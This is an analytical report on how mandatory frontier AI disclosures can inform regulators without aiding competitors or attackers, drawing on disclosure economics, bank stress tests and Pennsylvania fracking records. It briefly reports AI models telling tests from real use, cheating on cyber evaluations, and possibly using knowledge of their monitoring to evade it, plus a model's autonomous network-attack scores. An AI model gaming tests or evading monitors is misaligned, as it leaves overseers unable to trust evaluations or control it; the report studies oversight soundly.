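# Designing Mandatory Frontier AI Disclosures That Inform Overseers Without Aiding Competitors or Attackers

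## What an AI developer knows, who wants to know it, and who should not

Frontier AI disclosure is the reporting of how a company built one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, what tests it ran, what protections it added and what went wrong. Several laws identify these companies, called frontier developers, by a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their reports may go to a regulator, a government laboratory or a public website. An overseer is anyone with the task of judging a developer's safety, including the public when a report is published. A fact that helps an overseer can also help a rival copy the model or help an attacker get around its protections.

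### How a model comes about

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes six stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean data from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a large mesh of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and architecture is the plan of the network (its size, its layers and how its parts connect). AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), less than a hundredth of the legal threshold.

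The next stage is post-training, in which developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. They then build software around it, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, or tools that let it act by itself as an "agent". Once they deploy the model, they monitor it in use and update it.

Throughout this process, developers run safety evaluations to check whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, or whether a safeguard works. Some evaluations are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In others, called red-teaming, people act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system. Neither kind is very reliable yet. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. This is one reason overseers ask for more than the results.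 A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk; twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A model report, or system card, is released with a particular model and covers its uses, test results and safeguards.

Developers use their models a good deal before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists its uses as research, programming, testing other models and generating training data for the next one. A faulty model used in these ways could distort safety research or corrupt its successor, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

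*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) counts seven sources of the imbalance between AI companies and people who need evidence from them, including the model, its data, internal documentation, usage logs and the tools for analysing them. For safety oversight the list of facts comes to roughly this:

| Fact | What the developer holds | What an overseer could judge from it | Who else could use it |
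|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations, chips, length of runs | Whether a legal threshold applies; how fast the developer is scaling up | Competitors |
| Architecture | Size, design, relation to earlier models | Whether safety findings on one model may carry over to another | Competitors |
| Training data | Sources, licences, filtering | Whether the developer removed dangerous material, such as knowledge of biological threats | Competitors; attackers who want to plant bad data |
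| Evaluations | Methods, scores, transcripts | What the model can do, and how sure anyone can be | Both, depending on detail |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors, protection of the weights, results of attempts to break them | Whether the protection holds | Mainly attackers |
| Internal deployment | Tasks, degree of autonomy, share of work that humans check | Risks that arise before release | Competitors (working methods); attackers (monitoring) |
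| Incidents | Logs, causes, response | How often things fail in practice | Attackers, until the repair |

### Readers, wanted and unwanted

A regulator needs to know whether a company did what the law requires and what it promised. A government testing institute does its own experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, measures models' hacking ability and tries to defeat the monitors companies run on their own systems. Outside evaluators do similar work without state powers. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

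Business customers build products on a model and inherit its faults, so they have reason to ask questions, and they may get answers. Wan and colleagues, who score companies on 100 indicators of public transparency, found that the four developers selling mainly to businesses averaged more than double the score of the seven selling to both businesses and consumers. Four is a small group, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored no better than the typical company. Members of the public also have reason to want information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's policymakers, argues that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot harm from a technology, because governments have limited resources.

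Disclosures can also reach readers they are not meant for. A competitor may learn where to spend money, which design works, or that a new training run is under way. The profit a firm loses because a disclosure helps its competitors is the proprietary cost. Much of the information at stake consists of trade secrets, which are commercially valuable because they are kept secret. An attacker may be a criminal group, a hostile state, or a user trying to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The harm that follows because a disclosure helps an attacker is the security cost. Charnock and colleagues also include a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, among these readers because it could use a description of its own monitoring to evade that monitoring.

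Developers have another motive for silence that fits neither heading, which is that disclosing weak safeguards would embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries and confidential review can reduce this embarrassment but not remove it, since the regulator may be unimpressed too. The motive matters for disclosure design because readers of a redacted document, which is published with its protected passages removed, can't tell whether a redaction hides a real secret or only something embarrassing.

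AI developers may withhold more than they need to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that general descriptions of a risk rarely endanger anyone, while specific flaws should go first to the people able to fix them. It holds that companies could disclose a good deal more before facing a serious trade-off. That is more a judgement than a finding, but one result supports it. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies described how they stop people stealing their model weights, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when they decline to disclose other things.

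### Four choices and one hacking test

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats disclosure as two questions, what to reveal and to whom. In practice, timing and granularity also matter a lot. Granularity is the level of detail, which can be a yes or no, a range, or raw data.

A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks shows how these interact. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for a model that the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026.

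In the least detailed disclosure, the developer states only that the model can, by itself, attack small and weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. That is enough to show the public and legislators that the danger is real, and to give network owners a reason to install their security updates. An attacker learns that the model is worth obtaining, and a rival learns that a model can do this, but neither learns how.

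The scores are more informative. On expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours, it finished 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model. A regulator can use these scores to compare models and track trends. They also show a rival what score to beat and an attacker which model to prefer, but that is still not much help to either.

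But a score is hard to interpret without the method. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result may overstate the model's ability. It may also understate it, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and performance was still climbing at the cap. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its skill with the industrial part. An outside evaluator needs all of this. A competitor could use it to build a similar test, which would do little harm, but if the tasks themselves got out, a developer could train on them and report an inflated score. An attacker would learn from these details roughly how much computing to buy.

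Finally, there is the full transcript, which records every command the model issued and any reasoning it wrote down. AISI's account of the test includes no transcript, but some questions can't be answered without one. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a success rate does not show whether a model did the task or exploited a flaw in the test. AISI has since released a tool for following an agent's work and checking interpretations against the transcript. Transcripts would also seriously help attackers and competitors. An attacker would get a worked example of a break-in. A competitor could use the transcript for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples.

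In this case, each added level of detail helps the overseer, but most of the harm from disclosure comes from the most detailed levels. This supports publishing the finding, the scores and an outline of the method, and sending transcripts confidentially to a named overseer who must not pass them on. This pattern may not hold for other facts, such as training compute, where a single number may be exactly what a rival wants.

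The balance also depends on timing. Publishing a flaw is much less dangerous once it has been repaired. Commercial secrets also lose value with time. AISI found that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But the overseer's information goes out of date just as quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, task length would double more than twice between annual reports. For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose a report at every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, with some sensitive details going to regulators first and to the public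 after a short delay.

### Why not leave it to the companies?

Companies publish a fair amount voluntarily, but they can also stop. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that decline may come from changes to the index, since its makers rewrote many indicators and added new companies, but some of it is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that developers who disclose little do so largely by choice.

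Companies publish more about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 reported capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results on release, and only three gave evidence that their safeguards work. Companies have an incentive to report this way because capability scores help sell a product and risk findings may invite lawsuits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 developers and found that only three commit to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments.

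Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, with redactions where needed, partly so that companies could not withdraw these disclosures as models grow more powerful. This argument for a mandate holds up even though Anthropic already produced both documents and would have had less work to do than a company starting from nothing.

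California passed a disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53: companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check.

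### Where evidence can come from

Evidence on how to write disclosure rules well is scattered. Economic theory predicts when firms withhold information and what a mandate changes. Security researchers have studied what attackers do with published flaws, and court rulings and statutes limit what a government may demand. Some AI-specific questions can be studied directly, such as how much a compute figure reveals, what a reader can learn from existing model reports, and how confidential reviews have gone. Experts have also proposed ways to sort facts by who should see them.

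AI does not yet have a long record of mandatory reporting because the laws are too new, but other industries do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recalls that tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while campaigning to cast doubt on it, and that oil companies forecast global warming well but told the public it was uncertain. These cases show the harm of secrecy, but not what honest reporting would have revealed to competitors. A reporting rule also doesn't guarantee useful reports. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, draw on social science to describe three ways such rules fail: they require information that doesn't serve their stated goal, nobody enforces them, or the disclosures change neither companies' conduct nor the public's understanding.

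Measuring the effects of disclosure rules requires a natural experiment, in which a rule change or cutoff affects some firms but not others and researchers compare the two groups. Older industries offer many of these. Researchers can use them to look for information spillovers, the benefits one firm gets from another's disclosure, and to test whether the firms that had to report became safer. The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI changes faster than most regulated products and crosses borders more easily, and because a factory's accounts are a different kind of information from a model's weights.

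## Economic theory on when firms withhold and what a mandate changes

A disclosure law is worth having only if companies would otherwise withhold something. Two papers from 1981 describe conditions under which they would withhold nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six". A seller with more than six would have said so and charged more, so a careful buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

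When there are many firms, the best one discloses so that nobody mistakes it for an average one. That lowers the average quality of the firms still silent, which gives the next-best firm a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result in a "persuasion game", where an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. Milgrom suggests a regulated firm and its regulator as one example.

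If this held for AI, developers would publish their safety evaluations without any law, because readers would take a missing result for a bad one. As the index by Wan and colleagues shows, few of them do. At least one of the argument's assumptions must therefore fail, and there are several candidates:

- The firm knows how safe its product is, and readers know that it knows.
- Disclosure is free: it takes no effort and helps no competitor or attacker.
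- Firms tell the truth, and readers can check it cheaply.
- Readers know which facts to expect and think the worst when one is missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist and find disclosure less likely when more consumers are unaware that the product might do harm.
- Readers can take in everything. If a buyer can absorb only some of the facts, Milgrom shows, the seller may report just the most flattering ones.
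- Readers' opinion of the product affects the firm's profits.

Grossman concludes that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing where disclosure is free, but warns readers to treat this with extreme caution because it fails once disclosure is costly. There is also an exception when buyers don't know what to ask. Nobody buying a house can list every possible defect, so it saves trouble to make the seller report the known ones. An overseer facing a new AI model is in much the same position. But under a broad duty, sellers who fear lawsuits disclose everything they can think of, and buyers can no longer pick out what matters. For AI reports, this favours specific questions about known dangers, plus a duty to report any serious defect the developer has found, over a general duty to report whatever is "material".

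### What happens when disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost to the argument in 1983. Zhu, in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, sets out the resulting prices. If a firm discloses, investors pay the value it reveals minus the cost, c. If it stays silent, they pay the average value of the firms they would expect to stay silent. (Both prices also include a deduction for risk, which a simple example can leave out.)

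Let v be the quality of a developer's safety work, uniform between 0 and 1, and measure c on the same scale. Firms below some threshold t stay silent. Their quality averages t/2, so that is how readers value each of them. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the lowest 20% of firms stay silent. If every firm starts out silent, each is valued at 0.5, so any firm above 0.6 gains by disclosing. The firms still silent then average 0.3, so any firm above 0.4 gains too. The cut-off continues to fall, to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and the unraveling stops as it settles at 0.2. With c = 0.3, the lowest 60% stay silent. When c is 0.5 or more, every firm stays silent, because even a perfect firm would get at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by disclosing, and it can get that by staying silent.

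The model predicts that, in AI reports, developers will publish the items that cost them little to disclose and withhold the costly ones, and that silence about a costly item will be hard to interpret. At c = 0.3, for example, developers with qualities of 0.55 and 0.05 both stay silent, and readers value both at 0.3.

A mandate would make these two distinguishable, but every silent firm would then have to pay the disclosure cost, c = 0.3. The silent firms have an average quality of 0.3, and each earns 0.3 by staying silent. If they all had to disclose, they would earn 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 on average, a loss of c per firm. The rest of the effect is a transfer from the worse silent firms to the better ones.

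Whether society also loses c depends on who gets it. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, argue that competitors gain what a firm loses to them, so a government concerned with general welfare should give proprietary costs little weight. This is a useful corrective to company lobbying, but it doesn't cover harm from attackers, whose gains shouldn't count as a benefit. It also assumes the secret already exists, but the prospect of having to share a discovery may discourage a firm from making it.

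Lucas Mahieux models this second problem in *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Two firms each choose between an old production method and an untried one, and each can learn from the other's reported results. Without disclosure, neither learns from the other, so they may experiment too much. Under a mandate they may experiment too little, because each would rather let the other go first. If managers care only about long-term cash flow, the mandate still leads to better investment than no disclosure. If they also care about the current share price, voluntary disclosure leads to better investment than a mandate, because managers who can hide a failed experiment are more willing to try one, and they publish successes anyway. Measured effects of disclosure on innovation come from industries with longer reporting histories.

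Disclosure costs also vary in ways that the single number c leaves out. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. This definition covers both a secret training method and a poor safety result that would drive customers away, so a law that protects business secrets needs a narrower one. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, let the cost rise with the amount of private information a manager has. If this holds for AI, the developers with the most private information also lose the most by disclosing it.

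### Different readers, different channels

In 1983, Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modeled a firm that has a promising innovation and needs outside money. The firm can convince financiers by revealing some of its technical knowledge, but rivals use the same information in their own research, so it reveals only part of what it knows. Financiers believe the disclosure because a firm with less knowledge in reserve would lose too much to rivals by revealing as much.

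An AI developer in this position would publish enough about its model to impress investors but not enough for rivals to copy it. It would also withhold details that help rivals without impressing anyone, which probably include many facts about safeguards and internal deployment. The withheld information may be good news, unlike in the simple threshold model. For example, a developer with an unusually efficient way of monitoring its agents has a reason to hide it.

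A confidential channel lets a developer inform overseers without informing the public. If publication costs the developer 0.3 and a confidential report costs 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the share of developers that would stay silent falls from 60% to 20%. This is the main theoretical case for confidential reporting, and it is strong, but it assumes that confidential reports really do cost developers less. Suppose a confidential report costs nothing unless it leaks, and a leak costs as much as publication. The expected cost is then 0.3 times the probability of a leak, so a cost of 0.1 corresponds to a one-in-three chance of a leak. If developers thought a leak was certain, the expected cost would be 0.3, and as many would stay silent as under publication.

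The calculation also assumes that the developer values the regulator's good opinion as much as the public's, but a confidential report doesn't attract customers. If the regulator's reaction matters only a fraction k as much as the public's, the indifference condition becomes kt − c = kt/2, and the threshold becomes 2c/k. With c = 0.1 and k = 1/3, the threshold is 0.6 again, so the confidential channel doesn't lead the developer to disclose more. A voluntary confidential channel therefore needs some reward, such as fewer inspections or faster approval, and a mandatory one needs a penalty for silence.

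The model does not cover what the regulator does with the report. A regulator that has grown too close to the industry might read a bad result and do nothing, and nobody outside would know. A regulator without technical staff might not recognize that the result is bad. Milgrom's point about limited attention also applies, since a developer that knows its reader can handle only ten facts has a strong incentive to choose which ten to report. A confidential channel works only if the overseer has enough expertise to choose its own questions and someone else can check the overseer.

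### When silence might mean that nobody looked

Unraveling also fails if readers can't tell whether the firm has any information, as Ronald Dye pointed out in a 1985 paper. A firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news, even when disclosure is free.

The uniform example shows how much room this leaves. Let p be the probability that a developer has tested its model. The silent group consists of developers that didn't test, with an average quality of 1/2, and developers that tested and got a result below the threshold, with an average of t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent when its own quality equals the average of the silent group:

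t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

If readers think the probability that a developer has tested is p = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.41, so developers that tested hide the worst 41% of results. At p = 0.9 they hide the worst 24%, and at p = 0.99 they still hide the worst 9%.

This explanation fits published AI safety reports better than the simple cost model does, because it accounts for silence about results that contain no trade secret. If a developer publishes no result on, say, biological weapons, most readers cannot tell whether it ran the test and disliked the result or never ran it. A rule requiring each developer to list the tests it ran, without the results, would let readers separate the two cases and again treat silence about a listed test as a bad sign. The names of tests seldom reveal much to a rival or an attacker, but a developer could respond to the rule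 by not running the test.

### A duty to disclose can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses that response. In its model, each firm sells a different product, doesn't know how much harm the product will do, and can pay to find out. Buyers can't see whether a firm has tested. If silence is legal, a firm that tests publishes good results and hides bad ones, as in Dye's model. If the law requires firms to disclose whatever they know, buyers take silence to mean that the firm didn't test, so they expect average harm.

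The disclosure duty makes testing less attractive in two ways. A firm can no longer hide a bad result, and it loses less by not testing because buyers stop suspecting a silent firm of hiding something.

A numerical example in their appendix shows the mechanism. Nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is 4 with a probability of 25% or 6 with a probability of 75%. Production is free. A test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

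If a test shows a harm of 4, the firm can charge 1 and sell to everyone, earning 1 per potential buyer. If the test shows a harm of 6 and the firm must disclose this, only buyers who value the product at 7 will buy it, so the firm still charges 1 but earns only 0.1. An untested product under the disclosure duty has an expected harm of 5.5, so the firm charges the same few buyers 1.5 and earns 0.15. When silence is legal, buyers are more suspicious of silent firms, and the price falls to 1.29.

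| Per potential buyer | Duty to disclose | Silence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that buyers expect from a silent firm's product | 5.5 | 5.71 |
| Profit without a test | 0.15 | 0.129 |
| Expected profit with a test, before paying for it | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test | None | Those with a cost of 0.2 |
| Social welfare | 0.15 | 0.163 |

The duty lowers the value of the test to just below 0.2, so nobody tests and there is nothing to disclose. Social welfare (here, buyers' benefits minus harm and all costs) is lower than without the law.

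The result reverses when Polinsky and Shavell raise the probability of the lower harm to 80%. The test is then worth 0.22 to the firm even under the duty, so the same firms test under both rules. Welfare is 0.79 with the duty and 0.70 without it, because buyers make better choices when they see the bad results too. They found no simple condition that determines which rule is better. A duty stops only those tests whose cost lies between their value to the firm under the duty and their value without it. AI developers will keep measuring general capability whatever the law requires, because good scores help sell the product. A duty is most likely to stop expensive tests with little commercial use, such as a long search for hidden goals in a model.

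The economic model omits the best reason for an AI developer to test, which is that it can act on the dangers it finds. A firm in the model can respond to a danger only by changing its price, whereas an AI developer can retrain its system, add a safeguard or delay the release. This gives developers some reason to test under any disclosure rule, and it means the public loses more when a test is abandoned. However, letting firms stay silent helps in the model only because buyers receive more good news. Buyers never see the bad results, which are what a safety overseer most needs. This weakens the case for voluntary disclosure, though the warning that a mandate can discourage testing still holds.

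The results above also depend on liability. They still hold if firms pay only for harm caused by negligence, because firms then take enough care to avoid paying. If firms pay for all harm regardless of fault, buyers know they will be compensated and stop caring about risk, so the two disclosure rules become equivalent. This argument is more convincing for ordinary consumer products than for an AI catastrophe, in which victims might struggle to prove which model was involved and the damage might exceed everything the company owns.

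### Can the law simply require the tests?

Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the state could regulate testing perfectly, it should require firms to disclose what they know, since the duty could no longer discourage testing. Their examples show that actual rules fall far short of this. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame of set strength for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

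Required AI tests would have similar gaps, and developers could also put too little effort into them. Since a score can depend on the token limit, as in AISI's cyber evaluation, a developer could run a required test with a low limit, get a reassuring score and report it truthfully. A testing rule would have to specify the computing budget and the tools as well as the topic, and somebody would have to revise it every few months. It would also not cover dangers that nobody had thought of when it was written.

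A required minimum is still worthwhile, because developers could no longer claim not to know about the dangers on the list. An overseer can also discourage developers from staying ignorant of other dangers. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have some prior idea of their own risk, buyers should expect worse than average harm from a firm that chose not to test. AI developers do have some idea, from earlier models and quick preliminary tests, so an overseer could reasonably treat an affordable test that a developer skipped as a bad sign and ask for an explanation.

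A mandate's effects depend on the regulator's power to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm has information about its risks, since it can demand documents and question people under oath. They assume that a private auditor can't. If a regulator lacks this power, a developer can withhold a bad result under a mandate much as it could without one.

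### Publishing what the overseer finds

Overseers also run their own tests, and the closest theory on whether to publish the results comes from banking. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how a bank would survive an imagined crisis. The US Federal Reserve's 2013 exercise covered 18 large banks, and its scenario included 12% unemployment and a fall of more than 50% in share prices. The Federal Reserve published each bank's projected losses and capital, although regulators keep ordinary bank examinations confidential.

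Goldstein and Sapra see two benefits in publishing banks' stress test results. Investors can withdraw money from risky banks, which gives banks a reason to be careful. Publication also disciplines the regulator, because it is harder to go easy on a weak bank once the results are public. They attribute much of the success of the 2009 American test to regulators announcing in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. This argument is the best theoretical answer to regulatory capture, and it supports publishing at least an AI overseer's criteria and conclusions.

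They also describe four drawbacks of disclosure, which apply to AI to different degrees. One is that banks, which insure each other against sudden shortages of cash, can't insure a bank that everyone knows is in trouble. This has no real counterpart in AI. Another is that depositors have to guess what other depositors will do, so they give a public result more weight than its accuracy deserves, and a noisy result can start a run. AI customers have less reason to copy each other, but many might rely on the same official evaluation, and an error in it would mislead them all. A third drawback is that traders do less research when the regulator publishes, so the regulator learns less from market prices. Independent AI researchers might similarly lose interest in a question once an official answer exists, though a model's safety has no market price.

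The fourth cost, distorted incentives, applies to AI almost unchanged. Banks that know the regulator's model can arrange their loans to pass the test without becoming safer. Goldstein and Sapra compare this to students who have seen sample questions very close to the real exam. They recommend telling banks the basic elements of the test and keeping the full specification secret. For AI, this would mean publishing which dangers a test covers and how the overseer scores it, while keeping the tasks private.

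Frequent reporting can distort incentives too. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model in which a bank chooses between a project that pays early and a better one that pays late, and investors can't see which it chose. If the bank reports only at the end, it picks the better project. If it also reports midway, and enough of its investors plan to sell early, it picks the project that pays early to make the midway figures look good. An AI developer that has to publish safety scores every quarter might likewise add filters that raise the next score instead of doing slower work on the model itself. In the bank model, the problem disappears if investors can see which project the bank chose, so a frequent report should describe what the developer changed as well as the new score.

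Publication can also reduce what firms tell the overseer. Stress tests rely on data from the banks, and banks are reluctant to share information they expect the regulator to publish. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* makes the same point about routine annual examinations. AI overseers depend at least as heavily on developers for access to unreleased models and internal logs.

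As a compromise, Goldstein and Sapra prefer publishing totals for the whole banking system and being more careful with results for individual banks. But when the Federal Reserve planned in June 2020 to withhold individual results from a pandemic-related test, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure was the main point of the exercise and that anything less risked financial instability. The disagreement is limited, since Goldstein and Sapra accept that totals may not discipline individual banks enough, especially in a crisis. If an overseer does publish individual results, they want it to add details of each bank's risks and, for bad results, the corrective action.

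### Where AI developers differ from the firms in the models

Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveys two decades of research on disclosure and finds no unifying theory, only models that are "highly idiosyncratic (and highly stylized)". Economists built these models with shares, loans and consumer goods in mind, and frontier AI differs from these in ways that change some of the conclusions.

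There are very few frontier developers. Grossman's argument still holds, since it works even for a single seller, but the threshold model assumes that readers know roughly how quality varies across firms, and nobody knows this for a handful of companies whose products change every few months. Publishing only combined results also protects confidentiality less when there are few developers. If an overseer publishes the average of two developers' results, each can use its own to work out the other's. Polinsky and Shavell assume that every firm makes a different product, so that one firm's result reveals nothing about another's. Frontier models resemble each other, so a danger found in one is evidence about the rest. Each developer can therefore wait for another to pay for the test, which is a further reason to require some tests from everyone.

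Unraveling works because a buyer who suspects danger pays less, but the people at risk are often not the customers. Someone who buys a coding assistant may care very little whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. The fraction k from the confidential channel can also represent the share of total harm that buyers react to. If that share is a fifth (k = 0.2), a disclosure cost of 0.1 is enough to keep every developer silent (2 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 1). On this reasoning, market pressure will produce much less disclosure about catastrophic risk than about reliability or price. A mandate is therefore more valuable for catastrophic risk, but the regulator has to punish bad results because the mandate can't rely on customers to do so.

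Finally, the models leave out attackers. A developer's c includes the damage an attacker does to the developer, but not the damage to everyone else. If disclosing a safeguard's design costs the developer 0.1 and other people 0.4, the developer considers only the 0.1 and may publish something it should have kept private. For such facts, the law may need to restrict publication as well as require reporting.

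Attackers can also learn from what developers don't publish. If developers with strong safeguards publish the results of attempts to break them and developers with weak ones don't, unraveling informs the public but also shows attackers which developers are the easiest targets. A rule that requires every developer to give detailed results to the overseer, and bars them all from publishing those details, would remove that signal. It would also leave the better developers without a way to prove that they are better, unless the overseer published a coarser verdict, such as whether each developer had met a minimum standard.

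## Natural experiments on what competitors learn from mandated reports

Researchers need two things to find out what competitors learn from a mandated report: a rule that changed who could read it and a way to see what competitors did next. Shale gas drilling in Pennsylvania offers both. Drillers there use hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock to release the gas. The chemicals make up only 2–3% of the fluid and cost little, but the mixture can greatly affect a well's output. Companies kept their recipes secret instead of patenting them. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, studied what happened when the state made the recipes public.

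### From filing cabinets to a website

From February 2011, drillers had to give Pennsylvania's environmental regulator the name and concentration of the chemicals they used in each well. Anyone could ask to see these reports, but they had to find the well's permit number, file a records request, and book an appointment three or four weeks ahead. They could then read only about 25 paper reports in a day. Subscribers to a state database could read scanned copies, but staff often took 18 months or more to upload them. In April 2012 the state switched to FracFocus, a free public website. Each well's gas output was already public, so rivals could now see both the chemicals a company had used in a well and how much gas the well produced.

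The regulator was entitled to the same facts before and after the switch, and only rivals' access changed. The case is therefore unusually direct evidence on the choice between reporting to a regulator and reporting to everyone. Most studies of disclosure laws compare reporting with no reporting, and researchers usually can't see what firms were hiding before the law. Fetter and colleagues could, because they obtained the early reports, partly through public-records requests.

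The contrast is imperfect because many drillers posted recipes on FracFocus before they had to. Of the 4,862 wells in the study, 4,595 have recipes from FracFocus and only 267 from the state's files. But drillers often posted late, with a median delay of 113 days for wells fracked before April 2012 and 49 days for later wells. Fetter and colleagues therefore counted a recipe as visible only from the day it appeared on the website, and compared visible recipes with invisible ones. They have recipes for only about 100 wells from 2010, before the reporting duty began, so the study can't show whether reporting to the regulator did any harm of its own.

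### What the copiers gained

To measure how alike two recipes are, Fetter and colleagues used an index that runs from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (the same chemicals):

s = AB / (A + B − AB)

Here A is the share of one recipe, by concentration, made up of chemicals also found in the other, and B is the corresponding share of the other recipe. If both are 80%, the index is 0.67.

Across 11.8 million pairs of wells, pairs drilled by different companies scored about 0.19 to 0.20 lower on recipe similarity than pairs drilled by the same company. This gap shrank by only 0.009 to 0.013, or roughly 5–7%, when the later driller could have read the earlier recipe. But when Fetter and colleagues looked only at pairs from different companies with known fracturing contractors, visible recipes were slightly less alike (by 0.012). Sharing a contractor raised the similarity index by 0.10, a far larger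 effect than the website's, either because contractors carried knowledge from one driller to another or because they used much the same mixture for everyone.

Average similarity can miss copying, because a sensible driller would copy only the best. Fetter and colleagues measured productivity as gas output per foot of well in the first six months, and estimated how productive each company was. They then scored each new well by how closely its recipe resembled those of productive companies, separately for visible and invisible recipes. The estimates account for the driller's own productivity, the volume of fluid, the region, the gas price and the trend over time.

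Wells tended to have higher output when their recipes resembled good ones that outsiders could see, but resemblance to good recipes hidden from outsiders made no detectable difference. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on the score for resemblance to visible recipes raised predicted output by 29%, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot, for an otherwise average well drilled by a company called Hunt in the northeast of the state. The same move in fluid volume raised it by 16%. When Fetter and colleagues replaced their rough regional adjustment with an estimate of the gas underground, the effect of the visible-recipe score fell by about two-fifths but remained statistically significant.

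This result is odd, because a good recipe should work just as well when a driller hits on it by accident as when an engineer reads it in a rival's report. A later draft of *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) suggests an explanation. A report also shows where the well was, and Pennsylvania's shale is harder in the northeast than in the southwest. A driller who knows that a recipe worked on similar rock can adjust everything else to suit it. Consistent with this, the draft reports a gain only when the copied recipe was both visible and from the same region. The draft is unfinished and doesn't claim to prove that copying caused the gain. The companies that studied FracFocus most closely may also have been improving in other ways. Still, the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a method is worth much more to a rival when the report also shows where it worked and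 how well.

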